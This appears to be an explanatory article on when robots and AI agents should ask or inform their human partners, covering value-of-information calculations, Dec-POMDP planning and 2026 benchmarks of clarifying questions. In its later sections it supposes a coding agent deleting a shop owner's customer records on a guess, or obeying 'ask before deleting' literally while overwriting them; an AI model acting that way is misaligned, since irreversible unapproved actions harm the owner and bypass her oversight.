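In the burger kitchen, where both partners could see everything, teams with a two-way channel scored lowest. In the Block Dilemma, talking led pairs to a solution that no silent pair found. An agent with a message channel therefore has to judge when to use it. In a well-defined task, the designer can list the possible situations, actions and payoffs, so the agent can follow a simple rule. It should communicate when the value of communication, meaning the expected improvement in the outcome from exchanging a message, outweighs the time and attention the message takes.

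Suppose a robot passes parts to a person at a workbench and is 80% sure that the person wants part A rather than part B. It earns 10 points for passing the right part and loses 5 for the wrong one. It can also watch one more movement, which indicates the right part 90% of the time but loses it 1 point for the delay, or ask the person, who always answers correctly.

| Choice | Chance of the right part | Expected value |
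|---|---|---|
| Hand over part A now | 80% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 |
| Watch, then follow the movement | 90% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 7.5 |
| Ask | 100% | 10 minus the cost of asking |

The robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 2.5 points, and otherwise watch. A robot that compared asking only with acting immediately would value the answer at 3 points, so it would ask even if the penalty were 2.8 points, although watching would be better.

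Information has no value if it can't change the decision. Suppose the robot has worked with this person for weeks and is 95% sure they need part A. Choosing part A now is worth 9.25 points. If the robot watched first and saw the person move towards part B, it would still be 68% sure of part A and still choose it, so watching would only waste a point. Asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for it is less than 0.75 points. An agent that learns a person's habits should therefore need to ask less often.

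### Two partners who each see part of the situation

In the workbench example, only the robot had a decision to make. When both partners make decisions and each sees something different, the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for m agents with these parts:

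- S is the set of states, and the task starts in a known state s₀.
- Each agent i has its own actions aⁱ and its own observations oⁱ.
- P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the probability that the state changes from s to s′ when the agents take these actions.
- R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the expected reward, which all the agents share.
- O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) is the probability that the agents then observe o¹ to oᵐ.
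- T is the number of steps.

An agent's policy δⁱ specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have made so far. The problem is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward. At the workbench, the state would include the part the person needs, which the person observes but the robot does not. The agents share the reward, so the model covers only common-interest tasks.

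The number of policy combinations grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible observations and two actions per step, each agent has 64 policies for a two-step task, so a pair has 4,096 combinations. For three steps there are about 268 million, and for five steps about 2 × 10³⁷.

A single agent that sees only part of the situation can summarize its history as a probability for each state. An agent with a partner needs more than this, because its best action also depends on what the partner will do, which depends on what the partner has seen. Bernstein and colleagues prove that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

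Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares of a large grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a type of tile for its square, and the pair loses a point if the two tiles break the rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The agents are sure to avoid the penalty only if their policies together describe a correct tiling of the entire grid. Forty coin flips can pick two squares from a grid of over a million, so even a short task can encode a very large puzzle.

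This result concerns the worst case, and many tasks are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of problems that range from this level of difficulty down to those solvable in polynomial time. They also find that adding communication, direct or indirect, does not change the worst-case difficulty of any class they consider. Messages can improve the agents' performance, but the designer still has to work out when to send them.

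### Three ways to approximate the answer

In 2003, Goldman and Zilberstein extended the Dec-POMDP by adding messages, each of which subtracts from the shared reward. An agent then chooses messages the same way it chooses actions. This model defines the problem precisely, but finding an exact solution is feasible only for small tasks, so researchers look for approximate methods.

One shortcut is to let the agents act only on what they all know. In Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005), *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*, each agent tracks what the team might have observed and how likely each possibility is, then picks the joint action that is best on average. All the agents do the same calculation, so they pick the same joint action. An agent communicates its observations only when doing so would improve the team's performance.

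Suppose two robots are carrying a table towards two exits, one of which is blocked. Each exit is equally likely to be open. Reaching the open exit together earns 10 points, reaching the blocked one loses 20, and standing still earns 0. Each robot has a camera that identifies the open exit correctly 80% of the time. Based only on the knowledge they share, heading for either exit would lose 5 points on average, so both stand still.

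Now the left exit appears open on one robot's camera. If the robot reports this, both robots will be 80% sure and will go left, which is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The robot should send the message if sending it deducts fewer than 4 points. If the deduction is 6 points, the robot should look again instead. A second, independent look that agrees with the first raises the probability to 94% and the value of the message to about 8.2 points, so the robot should then send it.

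The robots never head for different exits, because neither acts on a private observation before sharing it. A robot may therefore stand still even when it is fairly sure which way to go. The method suits two robots running the same program better than a robot and a person, because a person who sees an open exit will probably walk towards it, whether or not the robot knows what they have seen.

Another shortcut is to estimate the value of a message as if the present moment were the only chance to send one. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, study this for agents whose separate jobs affect each other only through the shared reward. When either agent communicates, both share everything they know, at a total cost of C. Agent i communicates if the following is positive:

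Σ P(sⱼ) [V*(sᵢ, sⱼ) − V(sᵢ, sⱼ)] − C

The sum is over the partner's possible situations sⱼ, each with probability P(sⱼ). V* is the expected reward if the two share what they know and make a new plan, and V is the expected reward if they keep the old one.

Becker and colleagues found two errors in this estimate. The first is that it ignores the partner's own messages. In their example, Alice goes to buy ingredients while Bob starts cooking. By the formula, Bob should keep ringing her to find out whether the car has broken down or the shop has run out, even though she would ring him if something went wrong.

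Their numerical example can also be described with two exploring rovers. The first rover finds rock A or rock B with equal probability, while the second is heading to a site that goes well with A. The pair scores 12 if the finds match and 2 if they don't. If the first rover finds B, it can gain the pair 10 points by reporting it. The second rover doesn't know which rock the first has found, so it values asking at half of that, or 5 points.

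If each message subtracts 4.9 points, the second rover always asks, and the pair averages 12 − 4.9 = 7.1 points. If each message subtracts 5.1, the second rover stops asking questions, which were unnecessary, but the first still reports B, which happens half the time, so the pair averages 12 − 2.55 = 9.45. The pair therefore scores higher when the penalty for each message is larger. Becker and colleagues correct this by choosing both agents' message policies together.

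Silence then carries information too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice will have a problem, and she would ring Bob in nine out of ten such cases. If he hears nothing, the chance of a problem falls to about 1%. But he can draw this conclusion only if he knows when she would ring. Someone new to a robot doesn't know when it would speak, and repeated interaction is one way to learn this.

The second error is to ignore the option of communicating later. The workbench example contains this error because it treats watching and asking as alternatives. The robot could watch first and ask only if the movement points to part B, which happens 26% of the time. If the penalty for asking is 2 points, asking at once is worth 8 points and this plan is worth about 8.2. With this option, the robot should ask at once only if the penalty is below about 1.8 points, instead of 2.5.

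To correct this error, an agent compares the value of communicating now with the value of possibly communicating one or several steps later. In simulations with rovers and satellites, Becker and colleagues found that fixing both errors gave better results than the simple estimate, except when messages carried no penalty or were never useful. The method still isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, because it chooses the agents' other actions as if they would never communicate again. They may therefore avoid a good plan that depends on a later message. Carlin and Zilberstein (2009), who also worked on the first paper, likewise attribute excessive communication to these two errors.

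### Deciding when to speak to a person

Messages between machines mainly use time, power and bandwidth, while messages to people also take up their limited attention. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, told MIT News (2016) that too much information quickly overloads the human members of a team.

He was commenting on a method that Unhelkar and Shah (2016) describe in *ConTaCT*. It is meant for urgent tasks, such as disaster response, in which the agents' map may be wrong. An agent that discovers something new compares three estimates of the team's reward:

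- α, if it keeps to its old plan
- β, if it changes its own plan without telling anyone
- γ, if it tells the others and everyone makes a new plan, minus the cost of the message

The agent picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose a rescuer finds a corridor blocked. If no one else was going to use it, β is probably highest, because a silent detour is enough. If a colleague was also heading there, γ may be higher. Agents stand still less than in Roth and colleagues' method, because they can use what they have seen without announcing it.

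Unhelkar and Shah tested the method in simulated rescues, where every agent had to reach the same place before a deadline. About 30% of the squares on their maps were wrong. They compared it with silent teams and with teams whose members changed plans only after communicating. In 50 trials with five agents on a 10 × 10 grid and a message cost of 1, their table gives these results:

| Team | Successful trials | Messages in all trials |
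|---|---|---|
| ConTaCT | 70% | 32 |
| Changes plans only after communicating | 78% | 95 |
| Silent | 52% | 0 |

The paper's text gives 43 and 112 messages for this setting, but its table lists those figures for free messages. Whichever is correct, ConTaCT used over 60% fewer messages and succeeded in four fewer trials out of 50.

The messages were less clearly needed in the other settings. ConTaCT teams succeeded exactly as often as silent teams with two agents on a small grid and with five on a much larger one. No people took part in any of the trials. The method also assumes that each agent knows how the others plan, which is a strong assumption when one of them is a person.

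In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) tested a robot that decided whether, when and what to communicate while working with people. In their mock kitchen task, a person made four sandwiches while a robot arm filled four cups, and the two could not work at the same station at once. The robot could ask where the person was going, ask them to make the next sandwich at one of two stations, or say which of three places it was going to next.

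The method, called CommPlan, needs a model of the person. In this model, the person always has a current goal, such as the pantry or a wrapping station, which the robot can't see directly. The person's next movement depends on that goal, on where they are and on what the robot has said. Unhelkar and colleagues learned how people move from 12 recordings of three people doing the task without messages. They wrote the rest by hand, including the probability that a person standing at the pantry would do as the robot requested and the probability that a person would avoid a station the robot had said it was going to. They also assumed that people would answer 90% of questions, and that the robot would hear the correct answer 90% of the time.

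The robot also needed a cost for each interruption:

cost = ρₐ × ρᵦ^(1 − t/h)

Here t is the time since the robot's last message and h is the length of the interruption interval, which Unhelkar and colleagues set at 3 seconds. With ρₐ at 1 and ρᵦ at 15, the penalty for a new message is 15 points right after the last one, about 6 after one second, about 2.5 after two, and 1 after three seconds or more. The formula therefore discourages bursts of messages but penalizes an occasional one only slightly. They chose these values by comparing them with the task reward, not by measuring how much an interruption disturbs people.

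Every 0.3 seconds, the robot updated its estimate of the person's goal and planned its next movement or message. Fifteen people recruited on the MIT campus each did the task twice with this robot, twice with a silent one, and twice with one that followed hand-written rules, with the three versions in random order. Under the hand-written rules, the robot asked when it was unsure of the person's goal, announced each new activity, and made a request when it expected to get in the person's way.

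| Robot | Mean reward | Mean time | Mean number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

The reward is negative because the team lost points for time taken and for collisions. CommPlan earned a significantly higher reward than the silent robot (p < 0.05) and the robot with hand-written rules (p < 0.01). Differences in time (p = 0.11) and in people's ratings were not significant. The robot with hand-written rules had the lowest average reward even though it sent only one message fewer than CommPlan, so being able to communicate was not enough by itself.

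But better timing may not explain all of CommPlan's advantage. It planned its movements and messages together, so it could ask the person to use one station and then go to another itself. The robot with hand-written rules planned its movements without taking its messages into account. A fairer test of timing would give both robots the same planner and vary only when they spoke.

The experiment also used the same assumptions for every participant. Unhelkar and colleagues suggest estimating them for each person, which a robot could do over repeated interactions. For example, the workbench robot could track how often each person answers its questions. Suppose it has to choose between asking and watching, and watches whenever no answer comes. It should then ask only if the penalty for asking is at most 2.5 points times the chance of an answer. That limit is 2.25 points for someone who answers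 90% of the time and 1.5 for someone who answers 60%, so the robot would learn to ask the second person less often.

CommPlan assumes that both partners can see the full state of the task and that only their intentions are hidden. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs* (2023) deals with partners who may disagree about which plans are feasible. Its planner tracks what each partner believes about the other's beliefs. It can announce an intention, ask a question, or explain why a plan will or won't work.

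### A fixed threshold or a learned policy?

Pavlovian signalling uses a fixed threshold and needs no model of the person. It can make the same decisions as the cost–benefit rule if the designer picks the threshold well. Suppose a warning saves B points if the hazard comes, but always takes time worth c points. If the hazard has probability p, the agent should warn when pB is greater than c, so the right threshold is c/B. With B at 10 and c at 1, the agent should warn whenever the probability is above 10%.

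The threshold is correct only while B and c stay the same. In the Frost Hollow, B depends on how much heat the person could lose, which the co-agent can't see.

An agent can instead learn from reward when to send a cue, as the second foraging copilot did. Nobody has to specify B or c, and the policy can adapt to a particular partner. But the agent has to try out cues on the person, and some will be bad. The points also arrive some time after the cue, and the person may have heard other sounds by then. Pilarski and colleagues write that these delays, and the problem of working out which decision earned the points, need further thought.

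A designer could combine the two by starting from a calculated threshold and adjusting it based on rewards. This would spare the person the worst early cues, but it would not solve a problem that affects any agent learning from the results of its own messages.

### What would the message have achieved?

The value of a message is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. An agent observes only one of these outcomes. If it stays silent and the person misses a fruit, the agent sees the missed fruit but not whether a sound would have helped. The person might not have heard the sound, might not have trusted it, or might have been too far away.

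The foraging copilot adjusted its policy only after it had played a sound, so a run of unlucky results could make it stop playing sounds permanently. Suppose a cue gains a point 60% of the time and loses one 40% of the time, for an average gain of 0.2 points. There is a 6.4% chance that the first three cues all lose points. A copilot that then stopped playing the sound would never learn that the cue was useful. If the copilot instead overestimated a useless cue, it would keep playing it and getting results that could correct the error.

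Even those results can mislead the copilot, because a person who harvests a ripe fruit after a sound might have done so anyway. The copilot may therefore overrate cues that accompany success without causing it.

The agent could measure the difference directly by sending the cue at random half the time in similar situations and comparing the results. This takes a lot of data. If people succeed 70% of the time with a cue and 60% without it, the agent would need about 350 cases with the cue and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The person would also miss some useful warnings and get some needless ones, which could damage the trust that the agent depends on.

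CommPlan avoids this by using its model to predict the effect of each message. But these predictions came from its designers' assumptions rather than data. Unhelkar and colleagues explain that a robot has to follow some communication policy while it collects such data, and a poor policy can harm people's trust in the robot and their opinion of it.

In some tasks, an agent can work out afterwards what a message would have been worth. If the workbench robot silently hands over part A and the person puts it down and reaches for part B, the robot loses 5 points. It can tell that the person would have answered "B" if asked, and that handing over B would then have earned 10 points minus the penalty for asking. The robot can calculate this because it knows the points for each outcome and can count on an answer. With a less reliable partner, it would also have to estimate whether the person would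 have replied.

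## Why is it harder to know when to exchange information in open-ended settings?

The workbench robot could work out whether a question was worth asking because its designer had supplied all the numbers. In an open-ended setting, nobody lists the goals, the relevant facts or the possible messages beforehand, and any of them may change as the work goes on.

A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs by itself, sometimes for hours. Suppose a shop owner asks one to tidy up her customer database and "remove inactive customers", then turns to something else. Two hours later, the agent finds that the instruction has two readings. The owner may want these customers taken off the mailing list or their records deleted, which would also erase their past orders. The cost–benefit rule still applies, but the agent can't easily estimate either the cost or the benefit.

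| What the calculation needs | At the workbench | In the database task |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 80% for part A, 20% for part B | The agent must think of the readings itself and may miss a third, such as moving the records to an archive |
| Payoff of a better decision | 10 points for the right part, −5 for the wrong one | Nobody has put a price on the lost orders |
| Cost of interrupting | A fixed penalty | It depends on what the owner is doing and who else wants her attention |
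| What the person knows | Which part they need | The owner may not know that the orders would go too |
| A stable partner | The person needs the same part throughout | The owner may change her mind when she sees how many customers are affected |

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show what an agent could do if it had the probabilities. In their model, an agent lacks one requirement, which may or may not be somewhere in past records. It can search the records, get on with work that doesn't depend on the requirement, or ask a person and carry on while it waits. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

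pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance that a search succeeds falls from 30% on the first to 21% on the second, 14% on the third and 8% on the fourth, so the agent soon does better by asking. In the database task, p would be the chance that an old email settles what "remove" means, and the agent may have nothing to estimate it from. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows or can estimate p and α, and that every answer is correct.

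The payoff of an answer changes as the work goes on. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose an upper limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0)(1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If the answer was worth 10 points at the start and 60% of the actions depended on it, the answer is now worth at most 4 points. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo its actions. An agent can't restore records deleted without a backup, but it can often rewrite code.

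When an agent interrupts its owner, it breaks her concentration, has to wait for her answer, and loses some of her trust if it asks too much (*LHAW*, 2026). According to *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), software developers also need considerable time to rebuild their train of thought after an interruption, and make more errors as a result. If the owner has several agents at work, each question may hold up another. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each agent's question separately can't always put the questions in the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average penalty was 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for when to ask.

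The shop owner may not be able to answer even a well-timed question. When training a model to ask questions, *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore separates whether the information affects the result from whether the user can supply it. The owner may not understand "hard or soft delete?", but she can probably say whether she still needs the old orders.

She may also not have decided what she wants. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse conversations between real clients and programmers on Upwork, a freelancing website. Of the requirements that clients revealed after their initial request, an average of 69% came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came later, so a programmer who asked questions only at the start could have missed them.

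### From mixed initiative to clarifying questions

Eric Horvitz addressed this problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which is about systems where either the person or the program can take the next step. He argued that a program should weigh probabilities and drawbacks to decide when to act and when to involve the user.

Suppose the database agent is ready to delete the records. Deleting them gains 10 points if the owner wants that and loses 20 if she doesn't. Leaving them alone scores 0, and asking first subtracts 2. If p is the probability that she wants them deleted, deleting is worth 30p − 20 and asking is worth 10p − 2. The agent should therefore leave the records alone if p is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 90%, and delete them if it is above 90%. If a wrong deletion loses 200 points instead of 20, the 90% threshold rises to 99%.

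These limits don't help an agent that doesn't notice the second reading. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice missing, ambiguous or contradictory information in 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. Annotators had created three to five of these gaps in each task. An agent could ask questions at any time, and another language model answered in place of a human. It supplied the missing information if the question addressed one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

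The results for the software tasks were as follows. An agent completed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Gaps it failed to resolve | Questions that addressed no gap | Tasks completed with full information | Tasks completed when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 44% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 48% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 53% | 85% | 5% |
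| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% | 74% | 69% | 9% |

The agents missed most of the gaps, and for most models, about half or more of the questions they asked were unnecessary. The results in the last column look worse than those in the first because an agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task. If an agent has a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four only 13% of the time. The best result on the database queries was 39%, compared with 91% when the same model had full information.

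Trinh and colleagues also tested one model on the database queries without access to the database, and the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before starting work would therefore miss most of these gaps. Similarly, the database agent found the second reading only after two hours.

Training can help. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, which gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a new gap, lost 0.1 for each needless one, and received a bonus for the share of gaps it found. On 30 new tasks of each kind, it missed fewer gaps, asked a smaller share of needless questions, and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software, and vice versa. But these point values also determine how readily the model takes up the person's attention. Even without the bonus, a question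 raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap, so the model can still gain points by asking two needless questions for every useful one. The researchers chose these values, and a busy shop owner might choose different ones.

More recent models do much better when they are told to ask questions. Li and colleagues turned 100 Upwork jobs, each worth at least $4,000, into tasks with incomplete requests. The agents could ask a simulated client as many questions as they liked, but only before they started coding.

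| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, produced software that passed every test in 67% of tasks when it could ask questions. These results show that questions can be very valuable, but the agents were instructed to clarify important details, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have noticed the need to ask on their own. Li and colleagues also didn't count needless questions. Answers didn't always help either, since the agents later misdescribed 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

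### Is a late answer worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues measured the value of timing directly by controlling when agents received missing information. They used 84 task variants that lacked information and inserted a message supplying it at a set point in each run; the agents could not ask for it themselves. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information concerned the goal.

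| When the agent learned the goal | Short tasks with software tools (MCP-Atlas) | Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Their results for software repairs contradict this, since even the latest answers raised success from 46% to 71%, although each column of results rests on only about 20 combinations of model and task. One reason may be that agents can rewrite code. Two hours of work under the wrong reading is therefore a poor reason for the shop owner's agent not to ask.

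Three models then each worked through 100 sessions of simulated office work and chose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer sessions, 3% compared with 11%.

Gulati and colleagues classify GPT-5.2 as asking too much, yet it asked no questions in 48% of sessions, even though every task lacked some information. Some of the gaps were harmless, but a test in which every instruction is incomplete can't show how often an agent asks when nothing is missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by fully specifying half of its shopping and household tasks.

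### Rationing questions

An agent that asks too many questions may wear the person out. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 382 customer-service tasks with simulated customers, who revealed their preferences only when asked. They penalized each question by 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the customer had already answered it. Another language model judged how readable and worthwhile each question was.

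To check this measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they picked the conversation that scored higher on the measure as the more tiring one 75% of the time. The annotators only read the conversations, so their judgements may differ from those of people who had to answer the questions while doing something else.

Zhang and colleagues then limited the number of questions per task:

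| Maximum number of questions | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the cost–benefit rule in which the agent estimated how much it would learn about the customer's needs from an answer and asked only if that estimate exceeded a threshold. This version didn't reduce the cost at all. A better one might, but the result fits the view that an agent can't easily estimate these values in an open-ended task.

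Agents could ask too much and too little in the same task. Simulated shoppers withheld about seven requirements each, and agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of these requirements. A second check of each question against a record of the shopper's earlier answers helped the agents choose what to ask, removing 20% of the questions rated 4 or lower out of 10 but only 5% of those rated 8 or higher.

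The models also differed greatly in how much they gained from each question. On tasks for a phone company, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points out of 100 from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

The customers were simulated, which limits what we can conclude about people from these results. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the second check raised the reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when customers followed the tasks' original instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't know which kind of customer is more realistic.

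### Help that nobody asked for

A clarifying question at least concerns something the owner requested. An agent might also interrupt her to help with something she didn't ask about, such as a failed backup. It then has to judge whether she already knows, whether she cares, and whether this is a good moment to tell her.

Published false-alarm rates can be hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. *ProEvent* (2026) divides the number of needless interventions by the number of moments when the person needed no help. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), in its tests on a set of tasks called ProactiveBench, divides the number of rejected offers by the total number of offers.

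Suppose an agent watches the owner for 1,000 moments and she needs help at 50 of them. It offers help at 40 of those 50 and at 95 of the other 950. Under both definitions, it misses 20% of the times she needs help. But its false alarm rate is 95/950, or 10%, under the first definition and 95/135, or 70%, under the second. The second figure is closer to what the owner experiences, because seven in ten of the messages she opens are useless. An agent can therefore have a low false alarm rate under the first definition and still teach her to ignore it.

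The choice of test moments matters for the same reason. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends testing on a complete stream of moments, including those when the system should keep quiet, and stating whether the labels come from real users, experts, simulators or language models. ProactiveBench uses a reward model, a program that scores behaviour, to assess whether each offer or silence was right. *HALO* (2026) also tests timing by requiring every scenario to contain a moment when acting would be too early and a later one when it would be too late.

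*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) added unprompted help to a commercial-grade code editor and let professional developers use it in their own work for five days. A field study like this can capture deadlines, meetings and other demands on attention that a simulated user doesn't have.

An agent can also look for signs that it's a bad time to interrupt. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions when a developer is typing fast, making frequent corrections or running into many errors. Like other implicit cues, these are ambiguous, since a developer who keeps running into errors may be concentrating on a fix or may be stuck and want help.

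### Learning how a person wants to be asked

People differ in how they want an agent to consult them, so an agent that works repeatedly with the same person could learn that person's preferences. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as choosing its action based on the situation, its memory and a stored profile of the user's preferences. The agent builds this profile from past interaction, feedback or the user's direct statements.

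*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents with simulated users who had different preferences about questions. One user wants no questions, another can answer only at the beginning, and a third answers only multiple-choice questions. The reward penalises an agent that ignores these preferences. For example, with a user who likes to be consulted, the agent loses a point for each question short of three.

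This training can teach an agent to respect a fixed preference that a formula can describe. Real preferences often depend on the question. The shop owner may not want to be asked about file formats, but she would be furious if the agent deleted five years of orders to avoid bothering her.

The agent would also learn slowly from experience alone. Zhang and colleagues' agents asked 2.84 questions per session when they had no limit. At that rate, an agent might need 34 sessions to ask the roughly 96 questions required to estimate, within 10 percentage points, how often a person answers. During that time, the person could have changed jobs or become busier. As in well-defined tasks, the agent also learns little about the questions it never sends. It can get a first estimate much faster by asking the owner how she wants to be consulted, then adjust that estimate as they work together.

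None of these studies shows that, over repeated sessions, an agent gets better at judging when to interrupt a real person. The training study used the preferences of simulated users, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment kept its record of earlier answers for only one session.

### What OpenAI's intervention figure measures

Company data on long-running agents is relevant to this gap but may not fill it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours "required at least one intervention". The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents.

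The report is nearly right, but OpenAI wrote that over half of these tasks "involved 1 or more interventions" in the last six months, which doesn't mean the interventions were necessary. Help Net Security's wording does match OpenAI's own interpretation, since the company claims just before this that agents still require significant human steering. The four to eight hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agents ran. OpenAI sorted the tasks with an automated classifier and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

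The figure shows that people were often involved in successful long tasks. It does not show how well the agents judged when to ask, because OpenAI doesn't report who started each intervention. The shop owner's agent could produce the same count in very different ways:

| What happens | Interventions | The agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It asks what "remove" means, and she answers | 1 | Good |
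| She happens to look in and stops it from deleting the records | 1 | Poor |
| She adds a new request halfway through | 1 | Not tested |
| It guesses correctly without asking | 0 | Possibly just lucky |

The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed because the agent didn't ask when it should have. To measure the agents' judgement, OpenAI would need to record whether the agent or the person started each exchange, whether the answer changed the work, and which failures a question could have prevented.

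### Ask early, ask rarely or let the person decide?

The large gains in Li and colleagues' experiment are a reason for agents to ask early and often, as is the value of learning the goal near the start, when a few minutes of questions can save hours of work. But the shop owner's agent didn't discover the second reading until it had explored the database, so early questions can't replace later ones. Frequent questions may also make the owner less careful. If she has approved 20 trivial requests in a row, she may approve the deletion without reading the request, giving the agent permission for something she never considered.

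Inferring silently makes sense when mistakes are easy to correct. The agent can take the inactive customers off the mailing list, keep their records, and note its assumption in the final report. If the user wanted the records gone, deleting them later takes a minute. The agent can also search her old emails first and work on other parts of the database in the meantime.

Inferring what a person wants without asking is much riskier when a step can't be undone, even if each guess is likely to be right. An agent that is right 95% of the time and makes 20 independent guesses has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong. The agent may also be overconfident, since the agents in Trinh and colleagues' tests overlooked most of the gaps in their software tasks. Those tests probably understate the danger, because each wrong guess counted as one failed task whether or not a person could have repaired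 the result.

If the person sets the rule, the agent doesn't have to guess how much their attention is worth. Zhang and colleagues note that this value differs between users and is unknown in advance. They calculate that people who would give up more than about two reward points to save one unit of attention are better off with a limit on questions, while others are better off without one. Some businesses already adjust such rules. According to Wang and colleagues, customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable pass cases to staff based on thresholds that the company can change when few staff are available.

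If the owner simply limits the agent to three questions, it may use them all on file formats and have none left when it reaches the deletion. Zhang and colleagues limited only optional questions and did not count confirmations that a company's policy required. The owner could likewise limit ordinary questions but require her explicit approval before any deletion. If she doesn't reply, the agent should keep the records and work on something else, so that an unread message causes a delay rather than data loss.

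She would still have to foresee which actions need her approval. An agent that follows "ask before deleting anything" literally might overwrite the old orders with a new table without asking, which also destroys them. To catch this, the agent has to recognise that the rule has two readings.
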